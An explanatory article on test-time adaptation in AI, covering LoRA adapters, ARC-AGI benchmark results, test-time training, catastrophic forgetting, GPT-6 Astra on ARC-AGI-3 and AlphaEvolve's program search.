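# What may follow test-time adaptation as the next major step in AI

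## What test-time adaptation does and what it leaves undone

Test-time adaptation covers methods that let an AI system change its behaviour to fit a new problem while solving it. The system may write out a long line of reasoning, test and correct many candidate solutions, or train briefly on the examples that came with the problem. Since 2024, these methods have produced the largest gains in AI reasoning. However, the system usually loses what it worked out when the session ends. Researchers disagree about what should come next, and the main candidates are more structured search, learning that lasts, and programs that modify themselves.

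### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network, and large models have many billions of them. During pretraining, developers feed the network a huge quantity of text and adjust the weights in small steps, each of which makes the token that actually came next a little more probable. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results, and developers have used it to train models that reason at length before they answer.

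Developers then normally freeze the weights and put the model into use. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the AI researcher François Chollet compares a frozen model to a static database, good at retrieving patterns close to its training data and poor at adapting to anything else. New information can still enter through the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, any documents, and the model's own output so far. Examples placed there can change what the model does without changing its weights, but the window empties when the session ends.

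There is a middle course between leaving the weights alone and retraining all of them, which for a large model is expensive. Engineers keep the original weights frozen and train a small addition, an adapter. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *ARCANA* (2026), which describes a puzzle-solving system, gives the usual formula for one weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a constant that scales what they add to W. Training changes only A and B, so removing them restores the original model exactly. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

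### The turn of 2024

Much of the evidence for the shift towards adaptation comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark that Chollet published in 2019 and whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, typically three, and a test grid whose output is missing. Each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, an input and its output. The solver has to find the rule that turns input into output and apply it to the test grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none requires more than a small child's grasp of objects, shapes and counting.

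The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through small programs. Four years later the record was 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), although language models had grown enormously. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored about 10%, while people scored more than 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. The 2024 contest raised the record on the hidden puzzles to 55.5% within months. Among systems that predict the answer grid directly, the best all trained on each puzzle as they encountered it, and none with frozen weights scored above 11%. Chollet says that research shifted that year from ever larger pretraining runs to systems that change their own state when they encounter something unfamiliar. By his account, a specialised version of OpenAI's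 o3 model then matched human performance on ARC-AGI-1. In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

Chollet has a stake in this account, since he built the benchmark to measure the ability he thinks pretraining fails to supply, and he runs a laboratory, Ndea, that pursues an alternative. There is also evidence that pretraining still matters a good deal. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) varied how much two small networks trained beforehand and on each test puzzle. VARC, which treats the grids as images, solved 35.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without pretraining and 40.0% at best with it. TRM, which passes its answer through the same few layers many times, went from 19.6% to 37.5%. The benefit of pretraining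 seems to depend heavily on the network's design, though each figure comes from a single run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that larger models score higher within each version of the benchmark, but could not determine whether this reflects better reasoning or training data that resembled the puzzles. It is safer to conclude that in 2024 pretraining stopped being enough by itself.

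### Three ways to adapt

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between methods that use signals from the problem to change a model's state and methods that use extra computation but typically leave no lasting change.

Long chains of reasoning are mostly extra computation. The model writes intermediate steps into its context window, testing ideas against the demonstrations and replacing those that fail. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, the chain works rather like a program that the model writes for the problem at hand. The length of these chains varies widely. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the contests, reported that on one ARC puzzle Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. It also noted that the slower modes produce longer chains even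 when the puzzle does not strictly need them.

A refinement loop repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and uses the feedback to improve it. The loop often runs in a scaffold, the code around a model that manages its prompts, tools, notes and retries. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry is a simple example. GPT-4o wrote thousands of candidate Python programs for each puzzle, an interpreter ran them on the demonstrations, and the model debugged the most promising failures. This solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles. Later entrants evolved their candidates over many rounds, some as Python code and some as plain English instructions.

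Test-time training updates weights, so the system has more than text to work with. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a refinement loop, in which the "program" is the network itself and gradient descent revises it. The categories overlap, and a strong system often uses all of them at once.

### One puzzle through test-time training

In a made-up puzzle, each of three demonstrations has an input grid showing a coloured shape floating in empty space and an output grid showing the same shape resting on the bottom row. The demonstrations are labelled (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), where x is an input grid and y is its output. The test input, x₄, has a yellow shape near the top. The method described below comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024).

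Three solved pairs make a very small training set, so the method turns them into practice puzzles. It holds out the third pair, shows the model the other two, and has the model predict y₃ from x₃. It then does the same with the second pair and the first. The two visible pairs can appear in either order, which gives six practice puzzles. The program makes more by rotating or mirroring every grid in a puzzle, or by swapping its colours. After a quarter turn, the shapes slide sideways instead of falling. This changes the rule, but all the pairs still follow the same one, so the model still gets practice at finding the rule they share. Akyürek and colleagues limit the set to 250 practice puzzles.

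The program next attaches a fresh adapter to the frozen model and trains it to make the correct outputs more probable. For the practice puzzle that shows pairs 1 and 2 and holds out pair 3, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log p(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃) − log p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)

p is the probability that the model, with its adapter, assigns to an output grid, given everything to the right of the bar. Each term in the loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. The term for y₃ covers the held-out pair, and the term for y₂ measures how well the model predicts pair 2's output with only pair 1 as a demonstration. Pair 1 has no term because nobody could infer the rule before seeing a demonstration. Training changes only A and B to reduce the sum of L over all the practice puzzles. Two passes over the puzzles are enough, which comes to at most 250 small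 updates.

With the trained adapter, the model reads all three demonstrations and x₄, then writes an output grid. It does the same for several rotated and mirrored versions of the puzzle. The program turns those outputs back to the original orientation and selects two grids to submit by vote. It then discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle with the same frozen model and a new adapter.

On the public evaluation puzzles, this procedure raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1%, though some of the gain probably comes from the voting. In trials on 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved 29 with the full recipe. It solved 16 fewer without the variants and 11 fewer when trained on bare input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles, so the details of the recipe matter a great deal. Scores on public puzzles may also be inflated, because the puzzles could have been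 in the base model's pretraining data. An ensemble of this method and a program-writing system scored 61.9% on the public set and 47.5% on puzzles that ARC Prize had not published.

### The scores of 2025

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version but makes the rules more complex. A puzzle may need several steps, each depending on the result of the one before, or a rule that applies only in certain contexts. Models such as GPT-4.5 scored 0% on it early on, and o3 scored 1 or 2%.

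The winner of that year's contest, a two-man NVIDIA team called NVARC, solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 each. Its entry combined test-time training with many synthetic puzzles, and NVIDIA describes the entry's core as a fine-tuned model of 4 billion weights. Vahdati and colleagues observe that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach their results. Much of the work therefore took place before the system received a test puzzle.

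Working outside the contest's limits on computing, a company called Poetiq built a refinement scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro without changing the model's weights. ARC Prize verified that the scaffold raised the model's score from 31% at $0.81 a puzzle to 54% at $31 a puzzle. The average person in ARC Prize's human tests scored about 60%. The scaffold made each puzzle 38 times as expensive to attempt, which works out to roughly $131 for each additional puzzle solved.

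These figures are now out of date. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $13.62 a puzzle. That is well above Poetiq's verified score, at less than half the cost. It is unclear how much of this score reflects general ability. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which the prompt had not mentioned. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, by accident or by design, but they could not say how much this helped.

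### Why the learning does not last

The procedure described above carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann trained a separate adapter for every puzzle, in 12 to 51 seconds depending on the model, and started from the same point each time. The four-hundredth puzzle therefore takes as much compute as the first. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found that raising the amount of training per puzzle about twentyfold improved accuracy in every comparison, by a median of 5 to 6 points, but increased VARC's compute for a 400-puzzle benchmark from between 12 and 18 GPU-hours to more than 190. A second run through the same puzzles would take the same amount of compute again.

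One way to retain what a model learns from a problem is to keep the adapter. Akyürek and colleagues tried something close to this when they trained one shared adapter on all the puzzles together. It solved 7 fewer of the 80 than separate adapters did. They suspect that ARC puzzles look so alike that the model cannot easily distinguish which rule applies to which puzzle, so the updates conflict. Sharing an adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks whose instructions differ clearly. Whether it helps to keep what the model learned from one problem therefore depends on how the problems relate.

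A more serious difficulty is continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge over time without losing the old. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers train a model on one task after another and examine it on all of them so far. The persistent problem is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities after an update on new material. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, traces the finding to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989.

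In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) reproduce this forgetting in a model of 2 million weights. They trained it first to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1,000. With each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. All four abilities depend on the same weights, and the loss for sorting contains no term for addition, so a change that improves sorting lowers the loss even if it ruins addition.

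This gives rise to what the field calls the trade-off between stability and plasticity. A network plastic enough to pick up new material quickly tends to overwrite what it had, and one stable enough to protect the old material learns slowly or poorly. Marek and colleagues doubt that the conflict is inherent. Their remedy adds a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_replay penalises a decline or drift in the model's predictions on older material, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If the old training data isn't available, a frozen copy of the model can generate a substitute. With this addition, the forgetting in the four-task experiment disappeared. Tests of general knowledge also showed almost no forgetting after a billion-weight Llama model was trained on the hardware language Verilog.

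Replay could not overcome the limits of a model's capacity. A model of 6 million weights that had trained on 17,000 tokens of text per weight was close to full, and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight had room for both. This matters in practice because developers often train small models on far more text than is economical for training alone, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, to get models that are cheap to run. Using an adapter does not reliably prevent forgetting either. In one experiment on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more. However, all these models are small, and the experiments had at most four tasks in a row, while a deployed system might face thousands of successive updates. Replay looks like a strong partial answer, but its behaviour at that scale is unknown.

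### Feedback, and who designs the learning

Unlike most problems outside benchmarks, ARC puzzles come with solved examples. Chollet and colleagues conclude in their 2025 report that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field when pretraining has covered the relevant knowledge and the task provides feedback that a system can verify. Writing code that must pass tests provides such feedback, but choosing a research question or a business strategy usually provides none, or provides it only years later.

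Even good feedback can be incomplete. Suppose that in the puzzle of the falling shapes, the shape in every demonstration started four cells above the bottom. A program that moves shapes down by four cells would pass all three checks but fail on the test grid if the yellow shape started higher. A refinement loop that tries many candidates will find more such programs as well as more correct ones, and checking them against the demonstrations cannot separate the two kinds.

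People also decide how the learning proceeds. Akyürek and colleagues chose the practice puzzles, the rotations and colour swaps, the loss, the adapter size, the number of passes and the voting scheme, and they tuned the settings on 80 puzzles. The system adapts to each puzzle within that recipe but never revises the recipe based on earlier puzzles. The same team had to drop much of the recipe for BIG-Bench Hard, because rotations don't apply to sentences. Training still beat ordinary prompting, by 57.8% to 50.5%, but accuracy on one task, evaluating Boolean expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. SEAL, in which a language model generates material for its own weight updates, is one attempt to move part of this design work into the model.

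### How to compare what might come next

Four questions help compare the candidates with one another and with present methods, which serve as the baseline. Does the method change an answer, a program, the weights, or the learning procedure? How long does the change last? Where does the feedback come from? What resources does the change require, and what does it damage? A better answer helps once, while a change to the learning procedure could improve or harm everything learned afterwards. A lasting change preserves mistakes as well as improvements, whereas a bad change that disappears within an hour needs no repair.

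| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Source of feedback | Cost or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of reasoning | The answer, by way of text in the context window | Until the window empties | The model's own checks | Many more tokens, sometimes for no gain |
| Test-time training | Weights, usually in an adapter | One problem | Solved examples in the problem | Computing time for every problem; interference if problems share an adapter |
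| Refinement loop in a scaffold | A candidate program or answer | One problem, unless someone stores the result | Runs of each candidate against the examples | Many model calls; candidates that pass the checks and are wrong |

Whether any successor is the "next major step" is a judgement, and people who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about it. A workable test is whether a method supplies a capability that scaling up today's methods would not supply at reasonable cost. The test must include cost because, with no limit on spending, almost any search would count as sufficient and no new method would ever be necessary. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues estimated that a search like Greenblatt's could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it generated and debugged some 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles.

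Poetiq's scaffold was useful, but it fails the test because a commercial model did better for less money within a few months. Other cases will be harder to judge, because a reasonable price depends on the problem. For example, $31 is far too much for a grid puzzle but trivial for a step towards a new drug. Prices also change quickly. Vahdati and colleagues report that the cost of strong ARC-AGI-1 scores fell 390-fold in a year, although they attribute much of the fall to systems that run fewer attempts in parallel. A candidate passes only if it does well on some task where long reasoning, repeated attempts and training on each problem still do badly at many times the normal price. That task could perhaps be an interactive one, like the games of ARC-AGI-3.

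## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and the reach of adaptation within a session

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%, and long reasoning seemed unable to solve them at a reasonable cost. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another. In both cases, Astra learned each game while playing it, using only text and reasoning from that game, with no change to its weights.

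Any candidate for the next step has to go beyond this result. A new kind of memory or self-modification that only helps a system learn an unfamiliar game in one sitting adds little to what adaptation within a session already achieves.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The earlier ARC puzzles came with solved demonstrations, but here the player has to gather evidence by acting. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing in the game changes while the player thinks. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covers only how to reply.

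Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has already met. In the game code-named cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket, another applies paint, and the player has to reproduce a target pattern shown in the top left corner. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid resembling existing games. They also required that at least two of about ten members of the public complete each game on first sight.

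ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its contest. The private games are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics, so a score on the public games is a poor guide to a score on the private ones.

### A score for efficiency

The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it succeeds. For each completed level, ARC Prize compares the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

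S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score, but blind trial and error is heavily penalised. The penalty is harsher in official tests because ARC Prize, to limit costs, stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A model that finishes on the last permitted move therefore scores 4%, and the model that needed 100 actions would score zero.

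Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a player that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or two thirds, however fast it is. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

ARC Prize revised this scoring once, on April 14, 2026. The baseline had been the second-best human result on each level, which a single lucky run could set, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. ARC Prize changed it to the median result among players who completed the level. It also raised the cap on h/a from 1 to 1.15, so that one slow level would no longer ruin the score of an otherwise excellent game. The changes added about half a percentage point to scores. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no later revision, so easier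 scoring cannot explain the rise that followed.

The human reference score of 100% means that some people solved each game, though most people did not solve most games. In ARC Prize's table for the public set, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. *momom2's Shortform* objects that only successful players enter the baseline, which guarantees a high human score. That is a fair criticism of the 100% figure, and it makes Astra's result look stronger. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, while the lower of Astra's scores, 62.7%, comes from the harder semi-private set.

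### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the record in March, with 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. Astra reached 62.7% on September 3. All four scores are for the semi-private games.

Before this rise, ARC Prize had studied why models failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs on the public games by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

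The most common failure was noticing what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined them into a plan for copying the target. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, and in other runs the models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger and Pong. They then wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

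Success could also mislead the models. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, and the model kept applying the same theory until the run ended. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often listed the right idea among many others but did not commit to it.

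### What a model can keep between moves

Some of these failures may have come from the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the official test, the software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames.

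ARC Prize calls its current version of these conditions the Standard harness. A model can choose which notes to keep throughout a game, but any plan it does not write down is lost by the next move.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the conversation, so the model does not have to work out the game again every turn. Compaction summarizes old material when the conversation grows too long, whereas the official test had dropped the old material. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

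OpenAI describes this increase as a tripling. The 7.8% often quoted for the same model comes from the semi-private games, for which OpenAI's post gives no corresponding result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from two sets of games of unequal difficulty.

By September ARC Prize had added a second official set-up, the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both set-ups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

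| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (notes only) | Score, Provider Adapter (retained reasoning and compaction) | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do well with notes alone, but reasoning effort hardly mattered when its earlier reasoning was preserved. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves and therefore fewer model calls. Much of the reasoning in the Standard test seems to have gone into rediscovering what the model had already worked out.

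The choice of score is disputed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers. That matters when comparing different companies' models, and Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" in his reply to OpenAI. He still accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all users of a company's API and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out software custom-made for the benchmark. On those terms, 62.7% is the better score for comparing companies, while 99.9% better measures how far adaptation within a session can go.

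Live Science also notes that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, as the results for maximum and high effort. OpenAI probably switched to its best run. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion here.

### Rules that the model writes for itself

ARC Prize singles out how Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, meaning written rules it could use to predict the effect of a move. The model expressed the mechanics as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

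An invented example based on cd82 shows why this helps. Suppose a model writes "K3: bucket turns 90°. K5: paints the facing side. Win: canvas = target." This line fits easily into a note or summary, whereas a single frame has 4,096 cells. The model can also use it to reason through a sequence of moves without using any actions. If K5 then paints the wrong side, the model knows which rule to correct. In the real game, Opus 4.7 had observed the first two facts and only failed to connect them to a goal.

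Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar. According to The Decoder, it translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen a model do before.

Until then, people had mostly supplied this structure from outside. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Schema, a scaffold that has a model write each game's mechanism as an executable program. The program must match what has happened in the game so far, and the model then uses it to plan. They report that Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified either figure. They also reran games that scored below 80, using a different model or more reasoning, and counted the better result.

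Scaffolds like this can depend heavily on the tasks their designers have seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The first result shows that the model could read the grids well enough once it had a suitable strategy, and the second shows that the strategy did not transfer.

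Astra formed such models of games it had not seen, without a scaffold that told it to. The paper had predicted that the most general scaffolding ideas would be built into models, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a technique outsiders applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. This precedent complicates the case for structured search, because a scaffold that forces a model to build and test explicit theories may be useful for only a few months before models do so unprompted. However, Astra's rules apply to one game at a time, while Chollet's research programme at his laboratory, Ndea, aims to build a growing library of reusable programs.

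### Whether knowledge still sets the limit

Astra's result also bears on Chollet and colleagues' January 2026 view that reliable automation depends on pretraining knowledge and verifiable feedback. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper repeats this claim and argues that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in the same way, and that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remain far off. On this view, current reasoning models would spread from field to field as companies paid for data and for programs that check the models' work, but going further would take new ideas.

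Astra's scores count against a strong version of the claim. The games need almost no outside knowledge, and their designers built them to be unlike one another. Astra played private games, so nobody could have given it knowledge of their rules beforehand. ARC Prize describes the model as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

A weaker version of this explanation is still possible, in which training covered the whole genre. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how this could have happened with the older grid puzzles. A developer has a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in the test is really new to the model. Developers have known the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games since a preview in July 2025, so they could have done the same with small games that have hidden rules, and Astra's scores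 cannot rule this out.

There is some evidence of this pattern for Opus 5. Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on material from the genre, although his test cannot identify what training data Anthropic used. Testing Astra on Witness would be more informative than running ARC-AGI-3 again.

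These results don't affect the claim about feedback, because every ARC-AGI-3 game meets that condition by signaling clearly when the player has completed a level. But less prior knowledge seems to be needed than the older claim suggested. Familiarity with small rule-governed worlds may be enough, without knowledge of the specific field.

### What the games leave untested

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day see Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had warned when it released the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but the games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and definite goals.

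The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. Because the rules are deterministic, a player who sees a key rotate a bucket once can usually rely on it to do so for the rest of the level. Noisy settings are harder because the same action may succeed one day and fail the next for reasons unrelated to the rule. A summary that leaves out the exceptions could then be seriously misleading. Astra's gains also have not extended to every kind of task. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

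ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether a system can choose its own goals. Players have to discover the aim of each game, which most benchmarks don't require, but an aim always exists and the game signals when they have reached it. A scientist choosing a research question has no such signal. ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve their successors.

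Every game in the benchmark is new to the model, which matters most for the question of a next step. Astra has to carry what it learns from level 1 to level 6 of a game, which it does very well, but not from one game to the next. On the four questions for comparing methods, it therefore resembles the earlier forms of test-time adaptation. The text in the context window changes, including the rules the model writes, and the change lasts for one game. Feedback comes from the game's response to each move and from the end of each level. A wrong rule can ruin a game, but nothing has to be repaired afterwards.

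The cost also recurs each time. The 99.9% run averaged about $340 a game across 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one solved, or roughly $20 a game. A system that retained what it learned might become cheaper to run over time. A fair test of the candidates would give each system a long series of related games, or preferably noisy tasks from real work, and measure whether the fiftieth takes fewer actions and less computing than the first. The comparison should include Astra with all its old notes in the context window, since some researchers argue that a long enough context makes other forms of lasting learning unnecessary.

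## Program search with an automatic scorer in AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover

GPT-6 Astra developed its theory of each game inside its context window. Structured search instead keeps many candidate solutions outside the model, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose which to develop further. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved on published mathematical results and saved computing power in Google's data centres this way. TTT-Discover, a 2026 system by researchers at Stanford University, NVIDIA and elsewhere, adds test-time training, so the model's weights change during the search. Both systems depend on an automatic scorer, a program that grades a proposed solution without a human.

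### Building on earlier attempts

The simplest way to use more computing power on a problem is best-of-N sampling, which means generating many independent answers and keeping the best one. Each attempt starts from scratch, so later attempts don't build on earlier results.

A structured search saves promising attempts and starts new ones from them. Suppose a good program requires 15 changes to some starting code, and a model has a one in ten chance of getting each change right. It would get all 15 right in a single attempt about once in 10¹⁵ tries. If the search saves the program after each correct change, it would need about 150 tries on average. This works only if each partial improvement raises the score, because the search uses scores to choose which programs to save.

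A good search spends most attempts on the best programs found so far and some on weaker or less explored ones. The highest-scoring program may not lead to further improvement, and a weaker program may be a few changes away from a much better one.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), a user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. The function runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The starting program must run but can be very crude.

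The system runs many cycles at once. In each cycle, it picks one program as the parent and a few others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs and their scores. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, some instructions, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. A language model then proposes edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent's code and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the scoring function on the resulting child program, and stores the child and its scores in the database so that it can be picked as a parent in later cycles.

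In one illustration, the parent is an image classifier that labels 86.2% of images correctly. The model's reply contains an argument that the network is too small, along with changes that increase its blocks from three to six and add a penalty on large weights so that the bigger network doesn't just memorise its training images. The scoring function would then train the new classifier and measure its accuracy.

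The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick proposals and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to make occasional better ones. Users can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, so that a broken program fails early and uses little compute.

The database has to preserve a variety of programs as well as the high-scoring ones. AlphaEvolve's method draws on two older ideas from evolutionary computing. MAP-Elites sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each. Island models run several populations partly in isolation, so that one early success does not take over all of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that can define the categories. A short program with a mediocre score may then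 survive because no other short program scores higher.

For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for the answer, rather than a program that is itself the answer. Each new program received the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to make large gains from random starting points, and later ones made fine adjustments.

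### Results against their baselines

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers, which works for matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. For example, multiplying two 16 by 16 matrices takes 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49² = 2,401.

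Novikov and colleagues qualify the claim to a 56-year record. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they don't extend to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve's 48 is a record for methods that extend this way and work with ordinary numbers. The winning program took 15 successive changes to the starting code.

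The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

For Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that ranks the machines on which a new job could run. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power is still free, and the leftover power is then useless. The formula is

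priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

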